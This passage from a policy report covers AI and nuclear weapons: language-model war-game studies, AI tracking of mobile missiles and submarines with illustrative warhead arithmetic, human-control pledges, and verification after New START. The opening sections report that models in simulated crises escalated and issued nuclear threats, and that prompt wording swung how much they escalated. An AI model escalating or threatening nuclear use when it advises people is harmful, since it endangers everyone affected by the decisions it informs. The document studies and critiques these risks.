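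Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that wording and settings have a large effect on one small model in one scenario, and they acknowledge that other models need testing. They also did not measure whether the countries achieved their goals. A model that recommended restraint regardless of the facts would lower its escalation score, but it would be useless as an adviser in a crisis that called for a firm response.

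Lower temperature might make a model more consistent, which would help with the unstable answers that Jensen and colleagues found at a temperature of 1, but the repeated answer could still be wrong. In an earlier benchmark that Elbaum and Panter describe, models differed widely in how much they escalated even at a temperature of zero. If fifty words in a prompt can make a model escalate less, a different fifty can probably make it escalate more. An organisation that relied on this method would need to control who could edit the prompt and to check the effect of every change.

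### How far the results apply

Both of the 2026 studies gave models a fixed list of actions, whereas a real adviser could suggest calling the other leader, consulting allies or waiting for better intelligence. The "None of the above" check suggests that the fixed list matters less for escalation than for arms control. Models rejected the list in 12 of 64 escalation answers, and across all topics, most of the alternatives they gave were combinations of listed options or listed options with conditions attached. But the check covered only single questions, and nobody has repeated Payne's game with free choice of action, where a model might choose a way out that is not on the ladder.

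The models also had nothing at stake, and they may have treated the crisis as a game to win. Human war games have the same weakness, and some players in the games Schneider and colleagues ran also launched nuclear attacks. It is therefore unsafe to compare how a model behaves in a game with how real governments have behaved since 1945. A fairer comparison would be with people playing Payne's game under the same rules.

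Neither study put a person between the model and the decision. An experienced adviser might reject a reckless suggestion or accept it because of automation bias. If 15% of a model's answers contain a nuclear threat, the harm depends on how advisers respond to them, so tests of decision support need to include the people who would use it.

The models in these studies are already becoming outdated. Payne expected newer versions to replace his soon and warned that they might behave differently. Some traits may last, since he found similar styles in an earlier tournament with older models, in which Gemini was ruthless and OpenAI's models cooperated even when it hurt them. The newest models in the benchmark, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, also predate the systems released in the second half of 2026. As of early October 2026, there appears to be no published nuclear-crisis test of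 those later systems. More capable models would not necessarily be more restrained, and a military that changed models would have to repeat its tests, including those with deadlines.

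## Finding mobile missiles and submarines, and the pull towards greater reliance on nuclear weapons

A leader can wait out a doubtful warning only if enough of the country's nuclear weapons would survive an attack to retaliate. Thick concrete protects missiles in silos, but mobile launchers and submarines survive by staying hidden. AI could make them more vulnerable by helping an attacker find them. States that feared this might rely more heavily on nuclear weapons, even if the attacker's search would have failed.

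### How software could find a launcher

Russia and China carry some of their nuclear missiles on large trucks. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said that crews hide these trucks by parking under netting, under bridges or in tunnels, and by driving in short bursts at night or under heavy cloud. An attacker would have to find every launcher deep inside hostile territory and destroy them all within minutes or hours.

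Satellites can now photograph the same place more often and in more detail than they used to. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, write that two of the French SPOT satellites launched from 1986 could photograph a given place once a day at a resolution of 10 metres. Planet's 21 SkySat satellites can do so six times a day at half a metre, and the company plans to increase this to up to 30 times a day.

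There are now too many of these pictures for people to look at them all. Austin Long of MIT, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, reports that machine learning already helps with much of the first sorting at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, whose images underlie much of American nuclear and conventional targeting. This kind of software is well suited to recognizing launchers because China parades them through Beijing, which gives developers plenty of photographs to train a classifier on.

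Even six evenly spaced satellite passes a day leave gaps of four hours, in which a launcher driving at 40 km/h could cover 160 km. Thirty passes would cut the gap to 48 minutes and the distance to 32 km. Ordinary cameras also need daylight and clear skies. Synthetic aperture radar, which makes images from orbit at night and through cloud, could fill many of those gaps.

### A worked example

Suppose that a satellite photographs a launcher just before it drives off at 40 km/h. Someone has to find it in the image, and a missile then takes 25 minutes to arrive. The warhead destroys any launcher within 3 km. By the time of impact the launcher could be anywhere in a circle whose radius is the distance it could have driven, so an attacker who wants to be sure has to cover the whole circle:

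warheads needed ≈ (speed × (processing time + flight time) ÷ destruction radius)²

| Image processing | Missile flight | Distance the launcher could drive | Warheads needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 25 minutes | 57 km | about 360 |
| 5 minutes | 25 minutes | 20 km | about 44 |
| Instant | 25 minutes | 17 km | about 31 |
| 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 10 km | about 11 |

Software that cut processing time from an hour to five minutes would reduce the number of warheads needed by almost nine-tenths. Faster processing beyond that would hardly reduce the number further, because the missile's flight time keeps it from falling below about 31.

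An attacker could lower that floor with a faster weapon. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* describes submarine missiles that would arrive in under ten minutes if launched from near the coast (the table's last row). The attacker could also send the warhead new coordinates in flight. If the last correction came five minutes before impact, the launcher could move only about 3 km in the time left, and at most three warheads would be needed. But the warhead would have to be able to manoeuvre, and the defender would have to be unable to jam its radio link.

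Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, suggests a third option in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, which is to keep conventional weapons circling nearby so they can strike as soon as the order comes. This would remove most of the flight time, but the weapons would have to survive Russian or Chinese air defences and, because they are conventional, hit the truck itself.

The formula doesn't account for terrain. A heavy truck keeps mostly to roads, so the attacker could ignore swamps and mountainsides and use fewer warheads. The formula also leaves out the overlap needed to avoid gaps between circles of destruction, which adds at least a fifth to the total. A launcher that drove twice as fast would require four times as many warheads. The figure of 44 is for a single launcher, so fifty widely scattered launchers would take about 2,200 warheads, more than the 1,550 deployed warheads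 that New START allowed each side.

### Following every launcher

An attacker could avoid these barrages by following the launchers continuously. In *Hide and Seek*, a doctoral thesis at MIT, MacDonald (2021) modelled how radar satellites might track them. He simulated how often different constellations would detect a launcher, estimated the area it could be in, and calculated how many warheads would cover that area in attacks on a strong and a weaker opponent. Tracking would require 50 or more satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars. He concluded that the system was unlikely to threaten mobile missiles seriously, because cheap or already available countermeasures would defeat it.

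His cost estimate may become outdated. Fetter and Sankaran put the cost of reaching orbit at about $65,000 per kilogram on the Space Shuttle and $1,500 on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy, and think the Falcon Heavy's successor might lower it to $500. Pimpale expects AI to make the engineering much cheaper as well. His argument about countermeasures seems more likely to hold, because cheaper satellites still can't see into tunnels.

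Decoys are particularly effective. If each launcher travelled with three convincing dummies, an attacker would need 176 warheads for every real launcher, instead of the 44 in the example. A state can also hang netting over roads, or jam the radar. In a war it might shoot down satellites and move its launchers through the gap in coverage, although the other side could take that as the start of a nuclear attack.

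A state could also feed false data to classifiers. It controls what foreign satellites record of its launchers, so it could spend years showing misleading shapes or routines. The classifiers would then learn to look for the wrong things, and their developers might not find out until a war.

Pimpale answers some of this well by pointing out that Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in known garrisons in peacetime. A surprise attack would catch them there, along with the bombers and most of the submarines, so netting on a forest road would not help. But this weakness is older than AI, because satellites could already photograph garrisons, and a government can reduce it by sending launchers out when tension rises. Pimpale says he is judging only whether such an attack is technically possible, and he leaves aside why a leader would risk one in peacetime.

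### Why submarines are harder

The area where a submarine could be grows after each sighting, as it does for a mobile launcher. A submarine moves more slowly than a truck, but it isn't confined to roads and can change depth. Saving an hour of processing would help a hunter who already had a fresh contact, but getting a contact and then keeping it is a much bigger problem.

Seawater blocks nearly all radar and radio waves, so navies hunt submarines mainly by sound. Only low-frequency sound travels far, and the ocean distorts it. Submarines are getting quieter, while shipping is adding to the background noise. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, notes that nuclear submarines are so hard to hear that they occasionally collide. American missile submarines can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean.

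AI might help detect submarines by combining signs that are too weak to mean much separately. These could include faint sounds, the disturbance a steel hull makes in the local magnetic field, or a slight surface wake that radar satellites might pick up. Asia Times argues that several such signs together could give a high-confidence detection, and that algorithms could learn how submarines behave and forecast where they will go.

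Stefanick answers that no algorithm can avoid the trade-off between missing submarines and raising false alarms. Suppose ten submarines are at sea in 30 million square kilometres, which a navy divides into 300,000 squares of 10 km by 10 km. If the software wrongly flags one square in 1,000, the navy has to check about 300 false contacts to find at most ten real ones. If the navy had an independent 90% chance of locating each submarine, it would have about a 35% chance of locating all ten. A single missed submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy.

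In the most recent study of the question, *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (2026), Sanchez compared quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. He found that the only combination that improves detection is AI applied to passive sonar, which listens without sending out pulses. He considers the gain modest and a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. Stefanick expects the submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

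Navies can protect their submarines by jamming sensors or playing recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) examines how warming alters the way sound travels underwater, which could also make sonar classifiers trained on old recordings less reliable.

Russian and Chinese missile submarines are easier to find than others because they are noisier and leave from ports near American allies. Both countries therefore keep them in protected waters close to home, known as bastions, guarded by ships, aircraft and attack submarines. Sensors are much easier to install and maintain there than off a distant enemy coast, so Stefanick expects new technology to protect missile submarines sooner than it threatens them. The number of US nuclear attack submarines in the Atlantic and Pacific, the main hunters of missile submarines, also fell from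 96 in 1985 to 50 in 2022.

Others are much less confident. The ANU National Security College's *Transparent Oceans?* (2020) warned that missile submarines might be unable to counter future detection methods. Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear policy at the State Department, told ChinaTalk that nobody should bet on hiding something hundreds of feet long for the next five to ten years, let alone fifty.

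Sanchez and Stefanick make the better case about known sensors, because they examined particular technologies, while McGuire reasons from the general trend. But navies keep their best methods secret. Winter-Levy cites research by Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green showing that the United States was better at tracking Soviet submarines from the 1960s to the 1980s than most people realised, so today's public studies could also underestimate how well navies can track submarines.

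### Shooting down what survives

An attacker would not have to destroy every weapon if it could intercept the rest. Pimpale thinks missile defence is what would make a disarming strike viable, although he calls current systems "grossly inadequate".

The United States has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles. Air University's *COTS and Space-Based Missile Defense* gives each a 58% chance of success, so four interceptors fired at one warhead would stop it about 97% of the time (1 − 0.42⁴ ≈ 0.97). At four per warhead, the 44 interceptors can engage 11 warheads. If a first strike destroyed 95% of an arsenal of 300 warheads, 15 would survive, and four of those would face no interceptor. The calculation overstates the defence's chances, since a decoy that fooled one interceptor would probably fool the other three.

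AI could help missile defences most by distinguishing warheads from decoys. Attackers can release light decoys that resemble warheads on radar and infrared sensors, and a classifier might find small differences between them. But its developers would have to learn what the decoys look like from the adversary's missile tests, and Winter-Levy points out that the adversary could alter those tests to mislead them. Decoys are also much cheaper than interceptors. He estimates that a shield that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles, but not Russia's, would cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years.

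Pimpale imagines AI lowering such costs enough for a superpower to afford about 100,000 interceptors in orbit by the mid-2030s. This is speculative, because it depends on AI automating factories and hardware design as well as software. Rivals would also have years to watch the interceptors going up, and could bypass them with weapons such as Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that Russia is developing and that is meant to cross thousands of miles of ocean.

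Even a partial missile defence could frighten a state with a small arsenal. Eleven interceptions would hardly matter to Russia, but they could stop most of what a smaller power had left after a first strike. AI tracking and AI-aided defence would therefore cause more alarm together than either would alone.

### Whether mutual vulnerability is ending

The argument that technology favours the attacker is older than the current interest in AI. American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* notes that two leading scholars warned in 2006 that the age of mutual assured destruction, in which neither side could escape retaliation, was ending. In 2017 the political scientists Lieber and Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* that accurate missiles were making hardened sites easier to destroy and that better sensors were making hidden forces easier to find. Gottemoeller (2021), who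 had led the American negotiating team for New START, warned that sensors everywhere, combined with big data analysis, were making mobile missiles and submarines vulnerable.

The debate has since turned to how a large lead in AI would affect nuclear deterrence. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, asked whether AI as capable as people would end deterrence. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large lead could. In his longer study, he estimates that a country with a sufficient lead would need two to five years to build the satellites, weapons and defences needed to do this. He expects the defender to adapt, but he also expects the attacker's AI to counter each new measure faster than the defender could produce another.

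Lalwani and Winter-Levy accept that very fast progress could open a period of vulnerability, but they doubt that a leader could use it. The attacker would have to find submarines, launchers and command posts at the same moment, and nobody can rehearse such an attack. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that gave the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. If software had an independent 99% chance of locating each of 100 launchers, it would have only a 37% chance of locating them all. Even a 95% effective attack would invite terrible retaliation.

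The Cold War is a partial test of what happens when submarines become easier to find. Pimpale says that the United States could detect and track almost all Soviet missile submarines in the 1980s. Winter-Levy thinks the US advantage was real but never enough for a disarming strike. On either account, Soviet submarines lost much of their concealment, and the United States did not attack.

Hiding will probably keep its advantage for large arsenals, because an attacker needs near-perfect knowledge of where the weapons are, and the defender only has to create enough doubt to deter an attack. Small arsenals are less secure. With ten launchers instead of 100, the chance of finding them all in the same calculation rises to 90%, and a small country has fewer roads on which to hide them. The speed of advances in detection could also matter more than the current state of the technology suggests. Many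 countermeasures are simple, but digging tunnels and building quieter submarines takes years.

### From doubt to greater reliance

Governments cannot inspect a rival's technology, so they have to act on what they believe about it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that both technological progress and beliefs about it can affect the risks that countries take in bringing AI into the nuclear domain. Vaddi does not think the oceans are close to becoming transparent, but he says a 10% increase in the risk to American submarines might change how the United States deploys its nuclear forces.

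A government that doubted its second-strike capability might adopt launch on warning, accepting the risk of launching on a false alarm. It could also keep more launchers on the road and more submarines at sea in peacetime. That would address Pimpale's point about garrisons, but a rival might mistake sudden dispersal for preparation to attack.

If a government feared that an attack would also cut its communications, it might delegate authority to launch. British submarines already carry a letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. Giving the same discretion to dozens of missile-truck crews would be far more dangerous, since any one of them could mistake a broken radio link for a nuclear strike.

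Building more weapons is the most straightforward response, but it can require a great many. Take a state with 300 warheads that expects an attack to destroy 80% of them, leaving 60. If better tracking raised that to 95%, only 15 would survive, and the state would need 1,200 warheads to expect 60 to survive again. Its rival would then have more targets to cover and a reason to build more weapons itself. The Federation of American Scientists warns of this kind of arms race.

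The same fear could obstruct arms reductions. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* suggests that states with newly vulnerable submarines might become less willing to cut bombers and land-based missiles. An article from Armed Forces Press (2025) proposes that the United States respond to better submarine detection with mobile land-based missiles and a national missile defence. The United States has so far avoided road-mobile missiles, partly because the public would dislike seeing them on highways. The missile defence might protect American launchers, but it would also make Russia and China worry more about their own ability to retaliate.

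None of these steps is inevitable. Decoys, tunnels and quieter submarines also restore confidence, without shortening a leader's decision time or adding warheads. Fetter and Sankaran point out that the technology behind better tracking can also protect nuclear forces. Large constellations of small satellites could replace the few that now carry warnings and orders, and would be much harder to disable. A state that can afford these measures would be wise to try them before adopting a faster launch policy.

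A state that fully trusted its ability to retaliate could still come to rely more on nuclear weapons if it expected to lose a conventional war against a rival with better military AI. Winter-Levy argues that confrontations between nuclear powers depend less on strength than on which side will run the greater risk. He notes that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet Russia can limit American pressure by threatening escalation. Pakistan threatens early nuclear use against a conventional attack for similar reasons. Better hiding places would not help a state worried about conventional defeat. It would want weapons it could plausibly use on a battlefield, and it might threaten to use them earlier. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* adds that some new technologies may achieve effects that once required nuclear weapons, which could tempt states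 to strike first.

A conventional war at sea could produce both fears at once. An American submarine that entered a bastion to hunt Chinese attack submarines would also threaten the missile submarines there, and China could not be sure which kind it was hunting. Stefanick cites a recommendation that the United States consider limiting such operations, even if that meant giving up some of its conventional advantage. Better AI detection would make such limits harder to keep, because the same sonar software would find both kinds of submarine.

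### Whether any state has changed its posture

States have adjusted their forces to tracking and missile defence before. The Soviet Union began keeping submarines in bastions late in the Cold War, and Russia and China still keep theirs near home because American submarines can detect them. Gottemoeller writes that Britain and France have long kept arsenals large enough to penetrate Moscow's missile defences. These are good precedents for the argument, though none of them involves AI.

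There is little evidence that AI itself is pushing states towards greater reliance on nuclear weapons. Kimball, in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), writes that the United States, China and Russia are upgrading their arsenals to close what they see as gaps in deterrence, including with more deployed long-range weapons and "more usable" tactical ones, but he does not attribute this to fear of AI tracking. Horowitz, in *Testimony Prepared for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2026), describes China's large submarine programme as an attempt to undermine American superiority under the sea, which is an ordinary military motive. China's move towards launch on warning would be consistent with a response to AI tracking, but the public record doesn't connect it to AI either.

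American spending, however, suggests continued confidence in missile submarines. The Navy has ranked its next class of them above all its other shipbuilding since 2013, and even McGuire, who worries about detection, would not cancel it. No nuclear-armed state appears to have said publicly that it changed its alert level, launch policy or arsenal because of AI tracking. A government that had made such a change would have good reason to keep quiet, since announcing it would reveal to rivals which forces it no longer trusted to stay hidden.

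## Pledges to keep humans in control of nuclear use

Governments have said much more about who will decide to use nuclear weapons than about the software that will help them decide. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control: the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan. The other two are Israel and North Korea.

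### The pledges in order

The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a fact sheet last reviewed in July 2026, collects the wording of these pledges. In January 2021 an American commission on AI and national security recommended that the main nuclear powers affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". Britain made a similar promise in June 2022, saying it would keep human political control of its nuclear weapons however it used AI.

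In August 2022 the United States, Britain and France jointly pledged to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign ..." on nuclear use. They did so at the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. Two months later the Biden administration's review of nuclear policy made the same promise, using the phrase human "in the loop". The Pentagon had defined that phrase in 2012, for weapons in general, to mean that a person must select the target and authorise the attack. A person "on the loop" can stop an automated attack, but the system can begin one without that person's approval.

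The wording did not spread easily. The State Department included the nuclear sentence in its 2023 draft of a declaration on military AI, but the current version omits it (Kimball, 2026, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*). Paul Dean, a State Department official, publicly asked China and Russia to match the American commitment (Thubron, *US seeks assurance from China and Russia that AI will never control*). China partly did so on 16 November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their sentence covers only the decision, whereas the 2022 pledge also covered informing it.

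Congress also chose narrow wording. The defence act for fiscal year 2025 made it American policy that AI must not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decisions on nuclear use. That requirement covers the steps after a president has decided. A bill introduced by Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu would require human oversight of the processes that inform a launch as well as those that execute it. The John Quincy Adams Society (2025), a foreign-policy group, recommends such a law, partly as a signal to China that could open more detailed talks.

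The Trump administration restated the pledge in May 2026. It no longer limited the pledge to "critical" actions and promised a human in the loop "in all cases", which makes its wording the broadest of the American texts.

| State | Wording | Date | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A human in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions" | 2026 | Preparing the decision and carrying it out |
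| United Kingdom | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" | 2022 | Control of the weapons; the joint pledge adds informing and executing |
| France | The joint pledge with the United States and Britain | 2022, cited again in 2026 | Informing and executing |
| China | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | 2024 | The decision |
| India | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | 2026 | Decisions |
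| Pakistan | Supports "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" | After a UN resolution of December 2024 | The decision, as a principle for all nuclear states |
| Russia | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | 2026 | Nuclear weapons in general |

Russia's place among the seven is the least certain. In December 2024 it told the United Nations that it considered human control over weapons with AI "an important constraint". But it opposed using terms such as "meaningful human control", the phrase Pakistan had used, in international agreements, because international law does not clearly define them. The 2026 wording, from Russia's report to the NPT review conference, describes its current practice and refers to "technological progress" without mentioning AI or the decision to launch. A count that required an explicit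 commitment on nuclear use would exclude Russia, leaving six.

### The vote at the United Nations

In October 2025 Mexico and five other countries proposed the General Assembly's first resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Mexico told the Assembly's disarmament committee that the draft had no budget and set up no new process, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025).

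In *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the UN General Assembly demanded that states maintain "human control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems until they have eliminated nuclear weapons. It urged nuclear states to publish policies affirming that their systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". It also asked them to tell other governments voluntarily how they put this into practice, as far as national security allowed. The preamble mentions shortened response windows, automation bias and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). The resolution is not legally binding.

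The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations lists the nine opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. All but the Central African Republic had voted against the draft in committee. China, India and Pakistan abstained. RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, points out that no nuclear-armed state voted for the resolution.

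France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered also for Britain and the United States, objected that the resolution did not "sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI, and in the next sentence repeated the three governments' own 2022 pledge. Their complaint has some basis, because the only benefits the resolution mentions concern disarmament, such as better verification. It omits fewer false alarms and faster checks on faulty sensors. Still, this seems a weak reason to oppose a text so close to their own policy when they could have abstained. The resolution's requests for human control over whole NC3 systems, and for published details of how that control works, may have troubled them more, though they did not say so.

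The United States made a much broader objection that week to a companion resolution on military AI as a whole. *A New World Order Requires Bold Action* (Bjertén and Varella, 2025) quotes its claim that deciding AI's future at the UN would be a "gross violation of national sovereignty". Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, sees the two American votes as parts of one outlook, which is plausible, although Britain and France did not vote against the companion resolution. Russia stayed out of the joint explanation, perhaps partly because it dislikes undefined terms and the Assembly never defined "human control and oversight".

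The Assembly also put the subject on the agenda of its 2026 session, but no follow-up text or vote appears to be public yet.

### The 2026 conference and the US-China dialogue

The next NPT review conference ended in May 2026 without a consensus. Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026) reports that a later UN resolution noted this failure. Because the members adopted no common wording on AI, the conference's record on human control consists mainly of what individual governments wrote in their own reports. According to Kimball, it was the third review conference in a row to fail, and the five nuclear powers in the treaty had removed from the final draft any commitment to begin disarmament negotiations.

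Before President Trump met President Xi in September 2026, Kimball urged them to open talks on rules for AI in nuclear weapons systems. The two governments announced a dialogue on AI that month, but they do not appear to have said whether it will cover nuclear use. The single sentence from 2024 is still the only text on AI and nuclear use that they are known to share.

### What a two-minute approval leaves open

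Suppose software merges the sensor data, rates an attack as almost certain and puts one retaliatory strike at the top of a list. The president has two minutes, reads the first line and approves the strike. The decision meets the wording of every pledge in the table because a person authorised it, even if the president had no practical way to question the rating.

Human control used to mean more than this. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* quotes a description of the traditional role, in which a person would also "verify and analyze the information" coming from the command system and deal with technical problems. Officers checked information in this way when they rejected the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. Two minutes is probably too short to check a recommendation, though it is long enough to approve one.

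A simple calculation shows how much the quality of the approval matters:

yearly risk of a mistaken launch = false recommendations to launch per year × chance that people approve one

Suppose the system produces one false recommendation every ten years. If people would approve one in a hundred of these, the risk of approving a false recommendation is 1 in 1,000 a year, or about 5% over fifty years. If haste or automation bias raised the approval rate to one in ten, the risk would rise to 1 in 100 a year, or about 40% over fifty years. These numbers are invented, but a government could keep its pledge equally well in either case.

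Shanahan distinguishes nuclear command and control, the president's exercise of authority, from NC3, the systems that support it. The Chinese and Indian wordings apply to command and control, while AI is entering NC3 and intelligence work outside both. The American and joint pledges are broader because they cover "informing" the decision, but no government has said how much a person must do to count as involved in informing it.

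Officials often reply that the software offers only decision support and that a person remains responsible. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation calls this misleading. The reassurance is weak for a launch-on-warning decision, in which the president can do little more than accept or reject what the staff present. It is much more reasonable in a crisis that lasts days or weeks, because advisers can ask where a claim came from and look for other evidence. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, therefore recommends judging the risks of AI within a country's whole nuclear posture. The same program would be more dangerous in a state that plans to launch before incoming missiles hit than in one that plans to wait.

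Adding a person may not always make the system safer, either. ChinaTalk asks what should happen when AI outperforms humans at tasks in which governments have insisted on a human in the loop. If software became better than officers at recognising false alarms, a rule that let officers overrule it in either direction could add errors. One answer is to let either the software or the officer stop a launch if a warning seems doubtful, but let only a person start one. This would reduce mistaken launches but make it more likely that a real warning goes unanswered. A state with second-strike capability can accept that risk more easily.

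### Turning the principle into rules

According to the Arms Control Association, the nuclear powers have not agreed on definitions or guidelines for AI in nuclear operations, and as of July 2026 they were not discussing how to enforce the principle. The association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues for using cooperative security agreements to turn the "broad political principle into operational safeguards." It appears in the November 2026 issue of the association's magazine, *Arms Control Today*, with a companion feature on reducing the risks of AI in nuclear weapons operations.

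Kimball has proposed the most specific safeguards. He wants nuclear states to build "firebreaks" into their command systems, automatic barriers that block any step towards nuclear use until a person approves it. AI that assists early warning would have no physical connection to launch authority, so a software fault could not set off a launch by itself. These safeguards would be worth having, but they might change little in the United States, where a warning already has to pass through people before it can lead to an order. They would not help the president in the two-minute case, because there the error reaches the president through a briefing rather than a link between computer systems.

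His proposed ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets, including targets picked during a war, would directly affect that case. Staff could no longer give the president a ranked list produced by an algorithm. But the ban would also mean losing the limited options that faster planning might add in a longer crisis. Strategic Command is unlikely to welcome the ban. Its commander told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission, though he was speaking of data analysis, not targeting.

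War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* instead recommends that states set a maximum acceptable probability of accidental launch. This would limit the danger itself, whether or not a person is in the loop. But, as with false alarms, nobody could run a system for long enough to confirm that accidents are rare enough. Engineers could estimate the risk from the failure rates of individual parts, but the chance of a frightened president making a mistake would be hard to estimate. A threshold would probably be more useful for comparing two designs than for certifying that either is safe.

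Giving leaders more time to decide might help more than any rule about software. Kimball also wants states to abandon plans for prompt retaliation. A president who did not have to respond before missiles hit could have a doubtful recommendation checked. Abandoning these plans is a much larger demand than a promise about AI, and a government that fears losing its silos would resist it.

### Checking a promise about secret software

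The Federation of American Scientists warns that countries may have no means of verifying human control over each other's nuclear weapons. Missile launchers are large enough for inspectors to count, but an operator can change software in minutes, and satellite images would not show the change.

Reading the program would be the most direct test, but no nuclear state is likely to let a rival do so, because the rival would learn the program's weaknesses. Even a full reading would show only what one copy did on one day. Inspectors could record a cryptographic fingerprint of the program, a short code that changes if anybody alters the program, and compare fingerprints on later visits without seeing the program. A match would show that this copy was unchanged, but not what it did or whether the state ran a different version elsewhere.

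Physical barriers are easier to check. A host could show visitors that a launch order from a particular command post requires a person to enter a code on a machine with no data link to the warning software. The visitors would still have to trust that there was no second post, and the tour might help them plan an attack on the one they saw. Inspecting equipment could not show whether a president's advisers had relied on an AI summary.

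Kimball proposes regular reports to an international expert group, along with independent audits, since reports alone would be easy to falsify. A foreign auditor would face the same secrecy as an inspector. A domestic auditor might get more access, as GAO did when it examined NORAD's warning computers after the false alarms. GAO published its findings in 1981, so foreign governments could read them although they had no part in the audit. Domestic audits work only in countries where auditors can publish findings that embarrass the armed forces without losing their jobs.

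### The value of an unverifiable pledge

A state may keep a promise that nobody can check if it has little reason to break it. AI Frontiers argues that leaders, especially authoritarian ones, do not want to hand the launch decision to a machine, and that China reserves the decision for the chairman of its Central Military Commission. This makes the pledge against automated launch fairly believable, but it also limits what the pledge achieves, since the pledge mostly forbids something leaders were not planning to do.

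The exception is a leader who fears being killed in a first strike, the fear that led the Soviet Union to build Perimeter. In that case, a public pledge might give the country's own officers and legislators a text to cite against a proposal for automatic retaliation. It could also make automated blackmail a little harder, because a government that had promised human control would have to renounce that promise to make the threat.

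National policy can change quickly, however. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports that the Trump administration pressed the AI company Anthropic to drop its human-in-the-loop requirements for autonomous weapons, and ordered its model removed from military systems when the company refused. The dispute was not about nuclear weapons, for which the administration has renewed the pledge, but it shows that officials can come to see human approval as a delay. Kimball considers policies and executive orders inadequate because they can be changed, and wants legislation and binding agreements.

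An unverifiable promise would be weakest if it covered decision support. A state that secretly used AI to prepare options faster might gain an advantage in a crisis, and its rivals would suspect this. Governments could begin by publishing the minimum checks that must take place before anyone recommends a nuclear strike, which would be a more modest step than a ban. They could do this in response to the General Assembly's request for voluntary information. A government that gave a false account would run some risk of exposure, at least in the United States, where hearings, declassified files and researchers such as Blair have already made much of the launch procedure public.

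## Counting missiles by satellite after New START

Missile launchers are far easier to check than promises about software. But satellites cannot see inside a closed silo, so American and Russian inspectors used to visit each other's bases. Those visits have ended, and two researchers have proposed that each country instead open its silos for the other's satellites to photograph, with AI helping to sort the images.

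### What New START limited

New START took effect in February 2011 and set three limits for each country: 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, 1,550 deployed warheads, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, including empty launchers. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* explains that the limit on empty launchers was meant to stop either side from quickly expanding its deployed force. The treaty did not limit warheads in storage or shorter-range weapons.

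Under New START, each country could carry out up to 18 inspections a year on the other's territory. *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) describes how they worked. Up to ten were at active missile, submarine and bomber bases, and up to eight were at places such as repair plants, test ranges and closed bases. At an active base, the inspectors picked a missile and the host showed them its front section, which holds the re-entry vehicles, the shells that carry warheads back through the atmosphere. A cover hid the exact shape of these vehicles, so the inspectors counted the bumps under it. If the host said that one of the objects was not nuclear, the inspectors could check with a radiation detector.

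This system had gaps too. The host had an hour to lock down a base after learning that inspectors had chosen it, which was often long enough for Russia to drive its mobile launchers away. Morić and Korda add that inspections rarely uncovered a violation directly, and that a refusal to cooperate or explain was a better sign of cheating.

The COVID-19 pandemic ended the inspections in 2020, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits?* (2026) notes, and the data exchanges stopped in 2023. Even so, the State Department said in January 2025 that it had high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the limits. It was less sure about small numbers of warheads, and reported that Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit" slightly during parts of 2024. The Federation of American Scientists points out that this judgement rested on national technical means, such as satellites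 and other remote sensors. It is therefore good evidence that these tools could rule out a large build-up without Russia's help, but not a small excess of warheads.

### What ended in February 2026

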